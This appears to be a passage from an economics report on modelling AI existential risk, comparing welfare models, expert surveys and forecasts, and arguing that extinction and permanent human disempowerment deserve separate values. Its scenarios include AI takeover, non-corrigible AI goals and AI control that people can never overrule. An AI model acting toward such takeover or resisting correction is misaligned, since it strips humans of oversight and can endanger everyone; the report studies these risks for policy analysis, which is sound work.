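In the simpler of Jones's two models, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of ending the world, a figure he made up for illustration. Society should keep using the AI until a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption, when the expected loss from the 1% risk equals the gain from 10% growth.

With log utility, the value of life rises so slowly that consumption has to grow 55-fold before society stops using the AI. This takes 40 years, by which time society has accepted a 1-in-3 chance of extinction. With a risk aversion of 2, society stops after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, society should not use the AI at all, even with log utility, because it should stop once a year of life is worth five times annual consumption, and a year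 of life is already worth six times.

In the second model, society makes a single choice. Without AI, its welfare is $U_0$. With AI, there is a probability $d$ that every human dies at once, which leaves welfare of zero, and a probability $1-d$ that everyone survives and welfare is $U_A$. Expected welfare with AI is therefore $d \times 0 + (1-d)\,U_A$, and society should use the AI if

$$U_0 < (1-d)\,U_A$$

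The risk cutoff $d^*$ is the value of $d$ that makes the two sides equal:

$$d^* = 1 - \frac{U_0}{U_A}$$

If AI would make the future 25% better, for example, the cutoff is 1 − 1/1.25, or 20%.

To put numbers on this, Jones assumes that consumption grows by 2% a year without AI and that 1% of people die each year. The future loses weight at 2% a year, of which half comes from deaths and half from impatience net of births. With a risk aversion of 2, welfare per person alive today is

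$$U_0 = \frac{7}{0.02} - \frac{1}{0.02+0.02} = 325$$

The first term is welfare if everyone were infinitely rich from the start, and the second is the welfare lost because they are not. If AI raises growth to 10%, the second term shrinks from 25 to about 8.3, which makes $U_A$ about 341.7 and the cutoff 4.9%. Faster growth can at most remove the second term. If AI also halves mortality, the first term rises from 350 to 467, because people live longer and there are more of them. This gain is far larger than any that growth can produce, and it raises the cutoff to 29%.

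| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log utility) | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

A society that cares more about the distant future is more cautious in some cases but not in others. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the cutoff for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1% with a risk aversion of 2. But if AI also halves mortality, the cutoff rises above 90%. In a simpler example with no discounting and a fixed number of births, doubling life expectancy doubles the population, and a planner who adds up everyone's utility would accept a 50% risk of extinction to achieve it.

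Jones's introduction mentions the risk that humans could be "left behind or even annihilated", but the second model covers only annihilation. Anyone who applies it has to count an outcome in which people are left behind but alive either in $d$, as if their lives were worth nothing, or in $1-d$, as if AI had gone perfectly well. The first choice would fit badly if these people were rich but had no influence, and the second would fit badly if they were destitute.

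### Growiec and Prettner's five failure modes

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, describe more ways for AI to go wrong. Their definition of existential risk includes cases in which humans survive but are stuck in "a drastically inferior state of affairs" and can no longer develop a civilization. They call the probability of such a disaster p(doom), a popular term that usually refers to extinction alone, and break it into four steps:

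- $p_1$ is the chance that AI able to do all economically valuable work better than people arrives within a given period.
- $p_2$ is the chance that it then takes over the most important decisions, so that people can no longer interfere.
- $p_3$ is the chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start.
- $p_4$ is the chance that its goals start out right but it is not "corrigible", meaning that it fails to correct them when circumstances change.

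Doom can come from bad goals at the start or from good goals that later go wrong, so

$$p(\text{doom}) = p_1p_2p_3 + p_1p_2(1-p_3)p_4$$

If each step has a 50% chance, p(doom) is about 19%. Growiec and Prettner know of no expert estimates of each step's probability, and they offer their own numbers only as illustrations.

The paper describes doom as "human extinction or permanent disempowerment" when it introduces the formula, but calculates the probability of doom by adding "the two paths that lead to extinction". Extinction and permanent disempowerment then share one probability, and the welfare calculations give both a value of zero.

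Disempowerment also appears in their best scenario, "cornucopia". They argue that very fast growth requires an AI takeover, since slow human decisions would hold the economy back, and they expect any takeover to be irreversible. The people in cornucopia are therefore rich and safe, but they can never overrule or replace the AI. They may still have some influence, because the AI keeps adjusting its goals to what is good for them. The model gives this outcome the full utility of its consumption, even though the definition of doom includes permanent disempowerment.

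The paper lists five ways in which a takeover could fail:

| Failure | Example | Effect in the model |
|---|---|---|
| The AI does not care about people | It turns all energy and materials into paperclips | Everyone dies at once |
| Its goal leaves out something people need | It stops providing fresh water or oxygen | Everyone dies once the AI has the technology to do without it |
| Its goal includes something lethal | It supplies a blissful but deadly new drug | Everyone dies, at once or later |
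| Side effects of growth build up | Pollution, weapons, or loss of agency and purpose | The yearly risk of extinction rises with consumption |
| The AI stops working | Nobody can run the robot factories it built | People try to rebuild, and may or may not succeed |

The first three end in extinction, so a survival term of zero is correct for them, but it is less suitable for the fourth. Growiec and Prettner write that these side effects could lead to gradual disempowerment and "permanent incapacitation", and they mention the suffering of people in a dystopia under AI rule. But the equation represents all of this as a rising chance of extinction. Until then, people get the full utility of their growing consumption, however little agency they have left. A thousand miserable years before extinction would therefore score the same as a thousand happy ones with the same consumption.

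The fifth failure is a collapse after the AI stops. People who have come to depend on it would have to restore what technology they could with their own labour, perhaps amid violent conflict. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that this might not be an existential threat, depending on the state of the world at the time. A model of this collapse would need consumption to fall and then either recover or stay low. Their calculations cover immediate extinction, extinction at a fixed date and a rising risk of extinction, but no case in which consumption falls and people survive.

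### How much risk their planner would accept

Growiec and Prettner ask what a benevolent planner would do if an AI takeover raised growth from 1.75% to 30% a year. In their main case, with risk aversion of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3%, the planner accepts an immediate extinction risk of up to 0.28%. (One passage prints 0.0028%, but the table and discussion give 0.28%.) If extinction is certain to come eventually, the planner accepts the takeover only if extinction comes at least 196 years later. If the yearly extinction risk grows with the logarithm of consumption, the planner never accepts the takeover.

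These answers depend heavily on risk aversion. With log utility, the planner accepts an immediate risk of up to 45%, but with a risk aversion of 2, the limit is about 1 in 87,000. The effect of patience also depends on risk aversion. Growiec and Prettner write that a more patient planner would accept a higher immediate risk. Their table shows this for log utility, but with a risk aversion of 1.5, cutting the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% lowers the acceptable risk from 0.28% to 0.08%.

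Their limits are far stricter than Jones's, mainly because they value life today much more highly relative to death. The published tables imply that people now consume about 47,000 times the amount at which life would be no better than death. With a risk aversion of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, whereas Jones uses six. To match Jones's figure, people would have to consume only 16 times that break-even level. The acceptable risk in the main case would then be about 16%, more than 50 times higher, with the same assumptions about AI and its dangers.

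Growiec and Prettner also calculate what share of consumption the planner would give up every year, forever, to remove the risk. They use log utility because, with higher risk aversion, the planner would give up almost everything or refuse to build the AI. At 30% growth and a 3% discount rate, removing a 10% chance of immediate extinction is worth 87.5% of consumption. Even after giving up seven-eighths of its consumption, a society growing that fast returns to its starting level in about seven years. Removing both the immediate risk and a further 10% risk of extinction after 50 years is worth 93.9%.

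These figures are less sensitive to the value of life. With Jones's figure, the 87.5% would fall only to about 80%. The conclusion that the world spends too little on AI safety is therefore much more secure than any particular limit on acceptable risk. But the calculation covers only what people would pay to prevent extinction, not what they would pay to avoid a future in which they lose control but stay alive and rich.

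### Jones on safety spending

In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that someone will build advanced AI and asks how much society should spend to make it safer. He starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the annual output per person of about $85,000.

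If $s$ is the share of income that goes to safety, the best choice satisfies

$$\frac{s}{1-s} = \eta \times \delta \times V$$

where $\eta$ is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, $\delta$ is the risk, and $V$ is the value of a person's remaining life in years of consumption. With cautious guesses of 0.01, 1% and 180, the right-hand side is 1.8%, so society should spend nearly 2% of its income.

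The full model gives a higher answer. Jones assumes a 1% risk over the next decade, that spending could remove at most half of it, and that spending a whole year's output would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years. Because the inputs are uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly chosen values. The best share to spend averaged 8.1% of output, and spending at least 1% was justified in 65% of the runs. In a third of the runs the best amount was zero, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it.

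Jones treats existential risk "just like we modeled mortality in the Covid-19 pandemic", so the only harm in the model is death. The main calculation gives no weight to future generations, so the loss of humanity's long-term future adds nothing to the 15.8%. Including as many future people as are alive today raises the figure to 29.5%.

The argument works for a risk of death but not for disempowerment. The $10 million figure comes from what people will pay to reduce their chance of dying, and it doesn't measure what they would pay to keep a say in the future. Jones cites survey medians of 5% or 10% as one reason to take the risk seriously, though the survey's questions covered severe disempowerment as well as extinction.

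### Growth that leads to safety

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) defines a catastrophe as human extinction or an "equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare". In conference slides the following month, Trammell and Aschenbrenner described it as an event that kills everyone or permanently sets global welfare to roughly zero. This definition fits a survival term well because it includes only outcomes worth about as little as extinction. It excludes comfortable disempowerment and any lock-in under which people still have reasonably good lives.

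In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, new technology raises the yearly risk of catastrophe, but society can lower the risk by giving up some consumption. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so they spend a growing share of their income on safety. The risk first rises and then falls, a pattern they call an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after the curve economists use for problems that get worse and then better as countries develop. If risk aversion is above 1, the risk falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely. That chance is about 65% in an illustrative simulation where the risk today is 0.1% a year.

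Faster progress can therefore make humanity safer by shortening the dangerous period. In the same simulation, a sudden jump to the technology of ten years from now raises the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points. If technology stopped advancing, the yearly risk would stay above zero forever, and a catastrophe would eventually be certain. In a December 2025 version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner criticize other work for assuming that stagnation is perfectly safe. The criticism applies to Jones's second model, in which a society that rejects AI faces no existential risk.

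They also consider a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. People would then live through the past century's nuclear standoffs and biotechnological dangers again, and enough repetitions would presumably end in catastrophe. So a collapse could do lasting harm even if civilization fully recovered, although the model does not include the risk of such a setback.

The model is least suited to disempowerment. Its hopeful result requires a planner who grows richer, values life more and tightens safety policy in response. After a permanent loss of control, people might be rich and value safety highly but have no power to change policy. One possible result is the fourth failure that Growiec and Prettner describe, in which an AI with fixed values ignores the danger that its growth creates, so the risk never starts to fall and extinction becomes certain in the long run.

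### Leigh's lecture and the racing models

In the Australian Treasury lecture, Leigh uses the survival term to separate extinction from ordinary disasters. Consumption drops in a recession or a war and later recovers, whereas extinction reduces the survival term to zero for good. He adds that a catastrophe that "permanently forecloses recovery" could belong in the same category as extinction, because in both cases "the future ends".

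Humanity survives an unrecovered collapse. In a world of poor farmers who never regained industry, the survival term would still equal one, and the loss would appear as permanently low consumption. Its size would depend on how badly the farmers lived and how much richer their descendants would otherwise have become. It could be close to the loss from extinction if the farmers' lives were barely worth living, and much smaller if their lives were good.

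Some recent models of AI races let the severity of a catastrophe vary. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries, one ahead of the other, that decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. It sets the chance of a catastrophe at 15% and varies the severity. If the catastrophe is severe enough, both countries prefer to pause. If it is less severe, the leader may pause while the other country races to catch up, or both may race. The catastrophe could be anything from a temporary setback to extinction, but each version of the game has only one. A modeller could include several by averaging their severity, but would first have to decide how severe each one was.

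By contrast, severity has no deterrent effect in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). If a rival's AI would harm a country as much as its own would, the country gains no safety by letting the rival go first, so the size of the loss does not affect when it deploys. This reasoning depends on everyone suffering equally, which is true of extinction but may not be true of lock-in. A permanent world dictatorship, for example, might suit the winning country's rulers and be a disaster for everyone else, and the size of the loss would then affect the decision.

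Environmental economists have long studied how ecosystems could change abruptly and permanently. A model of such a "regime shift" can include a separate level of welfare for the world after the change. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), on how fast to develop AI, cites several papers from this field. This work could be a starting point for modelling collapse or disempowerment.

### Why modellers use two outcomes

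The most obvious reason for binary coding is simplicity. Jones says he aims to understand the economic forces involved, and that some inputs cannot be measured precisely enough for an exact answer. Growiec and Prettner say they wanted a framework they could solve. With only two outcomes, a modeller needs one probability and one comparison of welfare. Each additional outcome needs its own probability and value, and both would be hard to estimate.

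Extinction is also easier to value than other outcomes, because economists have decades of evidence on what people pay to avoid death. Jones notes that existential risk and ordinary mortality are "in the same units". In his simpler model, a person's chance of surviving depends only on the sum of the two risks, so a cure for cancer can offset a chance of extinction.

Jones concedes that many people think the risks of individual death and human extinction should not count equally. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) gives one possible reason, which is that parents who die can leave children behind, while extinction kills the children too. Growiec and Prettner accept that people may therefore be more willing to risk their own deaths than the end of humanity. They argue that extra aversion to extinction would work like a higher discount rate, and they report results for a range of rates. Varying the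 rate changes the weight on extinction but doesn't address outcomes in which people survive.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner have a more technical reason for modelling total loss. Earlier economists, such as Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck, studied catastrophes equivalent to losing a fixed share of consumption. With the usual utility functions, rich and poor societies would give up the same share of their consumption to prevent such a loss. The Kuznets curve, however, depends on people devoting a larger share to safety as they get richer. They would do so to prevent a total loss, because a richer society has more to lose and gets less from its last dollar of consumption. If the main danger from AI were a permanent cut in living standards rather than extinction, growth would give people much less reason to become more careful.

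Binary coding can also be a cautious choice when deciding whether to spend more on safety. If preventing extinction alone justifies spending several per cent of output, preventing other disasters can only strengthen the case. This argument holds only if the probability in the model refers to extinction alone. If it also includes disempowerment, assigning that outcome a value of zero may overstate or understate the loss, depending on how people would live.

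## Probability estimates that combine the categories

The survey that Jones cites as a reason to take existential risk seriously did not measure the risk of extinction alone. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, all of whom had published at one of six leading AI conferences or journals in the previous year. About 15% of the people they contacted took part. Nearly all of them estimated the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but they did not all see the same question:

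| Cause named in the question | Deadline | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" | None | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | None | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "Future AI advances" | 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could lead to such an outcome, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Yet the median estimate for loss of control was twice as high as the median for all the ways together. The same gap appeared in the 2022 survey, so it is less likely to be a sampling accident. Perhaps naming a mechanism makes the outcome easier to imagine. The 100-year deadline left the median unchanged and lowered the mean by less than two percentage points.

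These answers can't be split into separate probabilities for extinction and disempowerment. A researcher who answered 5% may have meant a 5% chance of extinction, a 5% chance that humans survive but are permanently disempowered, or any mixture of the two. A more general question in the same survey asked how likely AI's long-run effect was to be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median answer was 5% and the mean was 9%. Those answers don't separate the outcomes either, because the question mentioned extinction only as an example.

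People who quote the survey often leave out disempowerment. Grace and colleagues present the answers under a heading that mentions only human extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports the 14.4% mean as "extinction risk". Individual forecasts are also described as if they covered only extinction. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) introduces Wikipedia's list of p(doom) estimates as probabilities of human extinction, but its footnote quotes Wikipedia's definition, which covers all "existentially catastrophic outcomes".

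The survey's wider scope only slightly weakens Jones's main result, because he assumes a risk of just 1%, well below the survey's medians. If extinction made up a fifth of the survey's 5%, the two numbers would match, but they would still cover different periods. Jones's 1% applies to roughly the next decade, while the survey's main question had no deadline.

The survey question is also too narrow to cover all existential catastrophes, because a respondent could reasonably exclude a permanent human dictatorship or an unrecovered collapse whose survivors governed themselves.

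### Later surveys

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, ran it again in 2024. In October 2025 she wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methodology that the results were coming soon. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, reused the survey's main question at a Harvard talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that Nate Soares wrote with Yudkowsky. They still combined extinction with disempowerment, and they told respondents to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after the talk, the median estimate rose from about 50% to about 70%. These people had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, so the figures don't show whether AI researchers' views have changed.

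Other recent surveys ask about different events. In October 2026 the publication Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers whether self-improving AI could plausibly pose a major risk to humanity within five years. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report of the results, 30.4% found this very plausible and 33.3% somewhat plausible. A "major risk" could mean almost anything, and calling it plausible doesn't assign it a probability.

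*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a three-round survey of 272 experts in late 2025. The experts thought that if society carried on as usual, 18 of 24 AI risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, and both thresholds are far below extinction. At the $10 million per life that US agencies use, a million deaths would be a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold.

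### Estimates that separate the outcomes

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, answered separate questions about extinction and mass death. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The superforecasters' medians were 2.13% and 0.38%. In both groups, the median for mass death was four to six times the median for extinction.

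The tournament counted a fall in population to below 5,000 as extinction, which is slightly looser than the strict definition. lbiii's *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (2024), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus, uses the same threshold, and its 76 forecasters put the chance at 2% in October 2025. Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2019) includes a forecast of whether an AI catastrophe, if one happens, will kill at least 95% of people. In December 2024, its 241 forecasters put the chance at 45%, with a range from 13% to 86%. A loss of 95% would leave about 400 million people, far more than Rodriguez thinks humanity would need to survive.

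None of these questions covers a takeover that leaves people alive. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, included that possibility in a set of personal estimates in April 2023. *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?* quotes two of them, a 22% chance of an AI takeover and a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Takeover accounts for 11 of the 20 percentage points, and other causes, such as a more destructive war, account for the other nine. He therefore expected about half of all takeovers to leave most people alive. He put the chance that humanity irreversibly damages its future at 46%, which also includes 15 points for other mistakes, such as creating a permanent dystopia.

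Christiano's "probability of doom" could thus be 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on which event a modeller had in mind, and none of these is a probability of extinction. Aird's (2020) database of existential-risk estimates lists an earlier figure of 10% from Christiano, which is his estimate of how much the risk of failing to align AI reduced the expected value of the future. Ord's entry is also about 10%, but it is the probability of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI by 2120. Aird warns that most estimates in each category are not of exactly the same thing.

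Greenblatt, in the Redwood Research notes, guesses that about half of the people alive would die in an AI takeover, on average, and that the chance of literal extinction would be about 25%. If Levin is right that a takeover would kill either few people or everyone, an average of 50% would instead imply nearly even odds of extinction. Freitas Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, compared a takeover with sets of past events it might resemble. In that rough exercise, the expected share of the world under AI control was far larger than the probability of extinction.

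The most recent large forecast again defines catastrophe by deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. The median expert gave this a 2% chance by 2100 if AI progress is slow until 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek report of a Bloomberg article, gives medians of 5% for experts and 2.4% for superforecasters without any assumption about progress. Experts also gave a roughly 25% chance that rapid progress would leave two more of the largest democracies under authoritarian rule by 2040. This is closer to lock-in, but the question did not require the new regimes to last.

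Some individual forecasts in 2026 were specifically about extinction. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called a 10% chance of AI killing all humans in that time "not an unreasonable estimate", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Hubinger's disagreement with the expert panel is larger than it looks, because the panel's median was 2% by 2050 for the much less severe event.

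| Who answered | When | Event | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5% or 10% |
| People at a Harvard talk | March 2026 | The same, if AI companies are largely unimpeded | Median about 50% before, 70% after |
| Tournament experts; superforecasters | 2022 | AI reduces the population to below 5,000 by 2100 | Medians 3%; 0.38% |
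| Tournament experts; superforecasters | 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Medians 12%; 2.13% |
| Expert panel; superforecasters | May–June 2026 | The same | Medians 5%; 2.4% |
| Metaculus forecasters | As of October 2025 | AI reduces the population to below 5,000 before 2100 | 2% |
| Metaculus forecasters | As of December 2024 | At least 95% of people die, if there is an AI catastrophe | 45% |
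| Paul Christiano | April 2023 | AI takeover | 22% |
| Paul Christiano | April 2023 | Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% |
| Paul Christiano | April 2023 | Humanity irreversibly damages its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | AI causes human extinction within a decade | More than 10% |

The table gives a 5% probability for two very different events. The estimate from the 2023 survey is for a permanent loss for the whole species, and the one from the 2026 panel is for a disaster that up to 90% of people could survive.

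### What a 5% risk is worth

Suppose an economist treats the survey's 5% as a risk of death. At $10 million per life, avoiding that risk is worth $500,000 per person, nearly six times annual US output per person. Now suppose that half of the 5% is disempowerment without deaths, in line with Christiano's view of takeovers. The risk of death is then 2.5%, and avoiding it is worth $250,000 per person. This method can't value the other 2.5%, because the $10 million applies only to deaths.

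Let $p_E$ be the probability of extinction, $p_D$ the probability of disempowerment without deaths, and $k$ the loss from disempowerment as a multiple of the loss from death. Avoiding both risks is then worth

$$\$10\text{ million} \times (p_E + k\,p_D)$$

per person. The figure of $500,000 is correct only if $k$ is one, meaning that people would regard a life without control as exactly as bad as death. If the disempowered lived comfortably and $k$ were 0.2, the right figure would be $300,000. If they lived in torment and $k$ were 2, it would be $750,000. The combined probability can therefore lead to too much spending or too little, and the survey gives no clue as to which.

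A forecast of mass death has to be adjusted for the share of people who would die. A 5% chance of a catastrophe that kills exactly 10% of people gives each person a 0.5% risk of dying, which is worth $50,000 to avoid. If the same catastrophe killed everyone, avoiding the risk would be worth $500,000.

The survey question also had no deadline, so a researcher could have been thinking of an extinction centuries away, while the value of a life applies to people who are alive now. Using the survey's mean of 16.2% instead of its median raises the original $500,000 to $1.6 million, a larger change than the 50–50 split makes.

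### Whether people can separate the outcomes

One defence of combined questions is that respondents could not meaningfully answer separate ones. The Forecasting Research Institute ran into this difficulty when defining existential catastrophe for its questions. Jhrosenberg explained in *All of Jhrosenberg's Comments + Replies* that the team had wanted to stay close to Ord's definition but struggled to find satisfactory criteria for deciding whether an "unrecoverable dystopia" had occurred. Forecasts in a contest have to be scored, and no judge could confirm that a dystopia would last forever. Extinction is easier to define, but if it happened, no one would be alive to score the forecasts.

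People may also not have precise probabilities in mind. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of AI's existential risk differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the question was asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included the odds of other rare events for comparison. AI researchers may be less affected by wording, but their higher answer to the narrower question suggests that it affects them too.

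However, people do give different answers for different outcomes, and they usually rate the worse outcomes as less likely. The tournament's experts and superforecasters both thought extinction much less likely than the death of a tenth of humanity. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 US adults, described in SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), 53% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% that it would become too advanced for humans to control. Soares is explicit that he means extinction. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, he speaks of "literally everyone on the planet dying".

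Another defence is that separating the outcomes would change little in practice. Greenblatt argues that people should act in much the same way whether they expect a takeover to kill 25% of humanity or 90%. That is reasonable advice for someone deciding whether to work on preventing takeovers, since both outcomes are terrible, but it doesn't carry over to cost-benefit analysis. With a 5% chance of takeover, a person's risk of death would be 1.25% or 4.5%, and eliminating that risk would be worth $125,000 or $450,000 per person.

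Estimates differ far more between people than between questions. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that participants worried about AI gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, while sceptics gave 0.12%, about 170 times less. Although separating the outcomes cannot settle a dispute of that size, people who disagree about the total risk may agree more closely about how it divides among the outcomes. In the tournament, the experts' median for extinction was eight times the superforecasters', yet it was 25% of their median for mass death, compared with 18% for the superforecasters. A ratio of medians is only a rough guide to what any one person believes, but it suggests that modellers could treat the total risk and extinction's share of it as separate inputs, with a much narrower range for the share. No such panel gave a separate probability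 for permanent disempowerment, so modellers have little evidence about its share beyond the guesses of people like Christiano and Greenblatt.

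## How the trade-off changes when each outcome has its own value

Surveys and forecasts give modellers some idea of how the total risk divides among the outcomes, but a welfare calculation also needs a value for each outcome. One small change lets Jones's rule for a single choice about AI include these values. This extension is original to this report, and its inputs are illustrative.

Let $p$ be the total probability of catastrophe, whether that means extinction, disempowerment or collapse. Let $v$ be the average welfare of those outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is, as a share of $U_A$, the welfare of a future in which AI succeeds. Society should use the AI if

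$$U_0 < (1-p)\,U_A + p\,v\,U_A$$

and the cutoff for the total risk is

$$p^* = \frac{d^*}{1-v}$$

where $d^*$ is Jones's cutoff for extinction. If the average catastrophe is worth nothing, $v$ is zero and Jones's answer stands. If it keeps half the value of success, each catastrophe costs half as much and society can accept twice the risk. If it is as far below extinction as success is above it, $v$ is −1 and society can accept only half the risk.

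### A worked example

With a risk aversion of 2, Jones's formula gives a person $7 - 1/c$ units of utility a year, where $c$ is consumption as a multiple of today's. At his effective discount rate of 2%, a constant yearly utility is worth 50 times as much in total. Welfare is 325 without AI and 341.7 with successful AI, so $d^*$ is 4.9%. Now suppose that a catastrophe could take three forms:

| Outcome | Share of catastrophes | What happens | Yearly utility per person alive today | Total welfare |
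|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 40% | Everyone dies | 0 | 0 |
| Disempowerment | 40% | Everyone lives, at today's consumption forever | 6 | 300 |
| Collapse | 20% | A tenth of people live, at a fifth of today's consumption | 0.2 | 10 |

The average catastrophe is worth 122, or about 36% of the value of success, which raises the cutoff from 4.9% to 7.6%. If the disempowered instead lived in torment worth −300, the average would be −118 and the cutoff would fall to 3.6%.

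The higher cutoff does not mean that society should accept more risk of extinction, because a total risk of 7.6% includes only 3% for extinction, along with 3% for disempowerment and 1.5% for collapse. Jones's 4.9% would allow too much extinction risk if a modeller applied it to extinction alone and treated the other two outcomes as successes. It would be too strict as a limit on all three risks combined, unless disempowered people were miserable.

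If successful AI also halved mortality, the same mix of catastrophes would raise Jones's 29% cutoff to about 40%. The factor $1-v$ also affects decisions about delay. A post for effective altruists about Jones's paper, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, adds a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from AI from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. Depending on the assumptions, the effect of the pause on the value of the future ranges from a loss of around 0.4% to a gain of 3.27%. Extinction is the only catastrophe in that model. If the average catastrophe kept 36% of the value of success, avoiding it would be worth roughly 36% less but the loss from waiting would stay the same, so a pause that was barely worthwhile would no longer be justified.

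The value for collapse is the least reliable number in the table. On Jones's scale, life becomes worse than death when consumption falls below a seventh of today's US average, or about $5,700 a year. Jones mentions that living standards in the least developed countries are about a fiftieth of American ones, which would give people there a yearly utility of −43. The formula is plainly wrong at such low incomes, since he fitted it to what Americans will pay for safety. If the survivors of a collapse consumed a tenth of today's average, the collapse would score −15 under the formula, worse than extinction. The cutoff would hardly change (7.4% instead of 7.6%) because so few people would be alive. Still, a modeller would do better to judge the survivors' lives directly.

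One published model already gives a catastrophe some value. Growiec and Prettner consider an AI that brings 50 years of rapid growth and then kills everyone because it cannot correct its goals. In their main case, the planner accepts a 1.2% chance of this, compared with 0.28% for immediate extinction. The extended rule explains the difference. At a 3% discount rate, about 78% of the welfare of success arrives in the first 50 years, so extinction after that loses only the remaining 22%. Subtracting a 0.003% risk of immediate extinction from the 0.28% and dividing by 0.22 gives roughly the 1.2% they report. Their model thus gives most of the value of success to a future in which humanity dies out after 50 prosperous years, and none to one in which an AI disempowers humanity at once but leaves it alive.

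### Why disempowerment can count as a gain

A deeper problem with giving disempowerment its own value is that the model can treat it as an improvement on the present. Suppose people permanently lose control but consume twice as much as they do today. Their yearly utility rises from 6 to 6.5. The total over time is 325, exactly the same as in a future without AI where people stay in control and grow 2% richer each year.

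At double consumption, the planner would therefore be indifferent between refusing the AI and accepting certain disempowerment. At triple consumption, disempowerment is worth 333, and the planner would choose it over refusal even if AI had no chance of success. The extended formula then gives a cutoff above 100%, which is impossible as a probability but correctly implies that disempowerment is better than refusal. If the disempowered also had 10% growth, their future would be worth 341.7, the same as success.

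This happens because the utility function contains only consumption. Better estimates of how rich the disempowered would be can't correct the problem, and high estimates would make it worse. Someone who thinks only living standards matter could accept the result, but anyone who regards a permanent loss of control as a loss in itself has to change what the model measures.

### A value for control

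The simplest remedy is to subtract a loss $\lambda$ from people's yearly utility when they have no control, which makes it $7 - 1/c - \lambda$. This is better than adding a bonus for people who do have control, because the estimates that put life today at 6 come from people who have whatever influence humans now have.

A natural way to choose $\lambda$ is to ask what share of their consumption people would give up to keep control:

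| Share of consumption people would give up | $\lambda$ | Consumption that would make up for losing control |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth | 0.25 | 1.33 times today's |
| A third | 0.5 | Twice today's |
| Half | 1 | Infinite |

The last row follows from Jones's assumption that utility has a ceiling. Infinite wealth is worth only one unit a year more than life today, so if losing control lowers utility by a full unit, no amount of money can make up for it. The loss can still be far less bad than death, which takes away six units. With $\lambda$ at 1 and consumption doubled, disempowerment is worth 275. In the earlier mix of catastrophes, that gives a cutoff of 7.3%, compared with 7.9% if control has no value.

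Asking people what they would give up for control can count some harms twice, because people want control partly to prevent later poverty or extinction, and a modeller may already count those dangers separately. The method also depends on people's preferences. If an AI had shaped its subjects to be content, they would give up nothing to regain control, and $\lambda$ would be zero in a world where the loss was hardest to reverse. A modeller could use the preferences of people today instead, but that would overrule the people living in that world.

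### A value for the long-run future

A second remedy is to count the value of what humanity could have become. Lowering the discount rate is not enough, even though Jones's baseline gives little weight to anything more than a century away, because the disempowered also go on consuming in the distant future. They get 6 units of utility a year at today's consumption, and even infinitely rich people get only 7, so comfortable disempowerment is always worth at least 86% of success, however patient the planner is.

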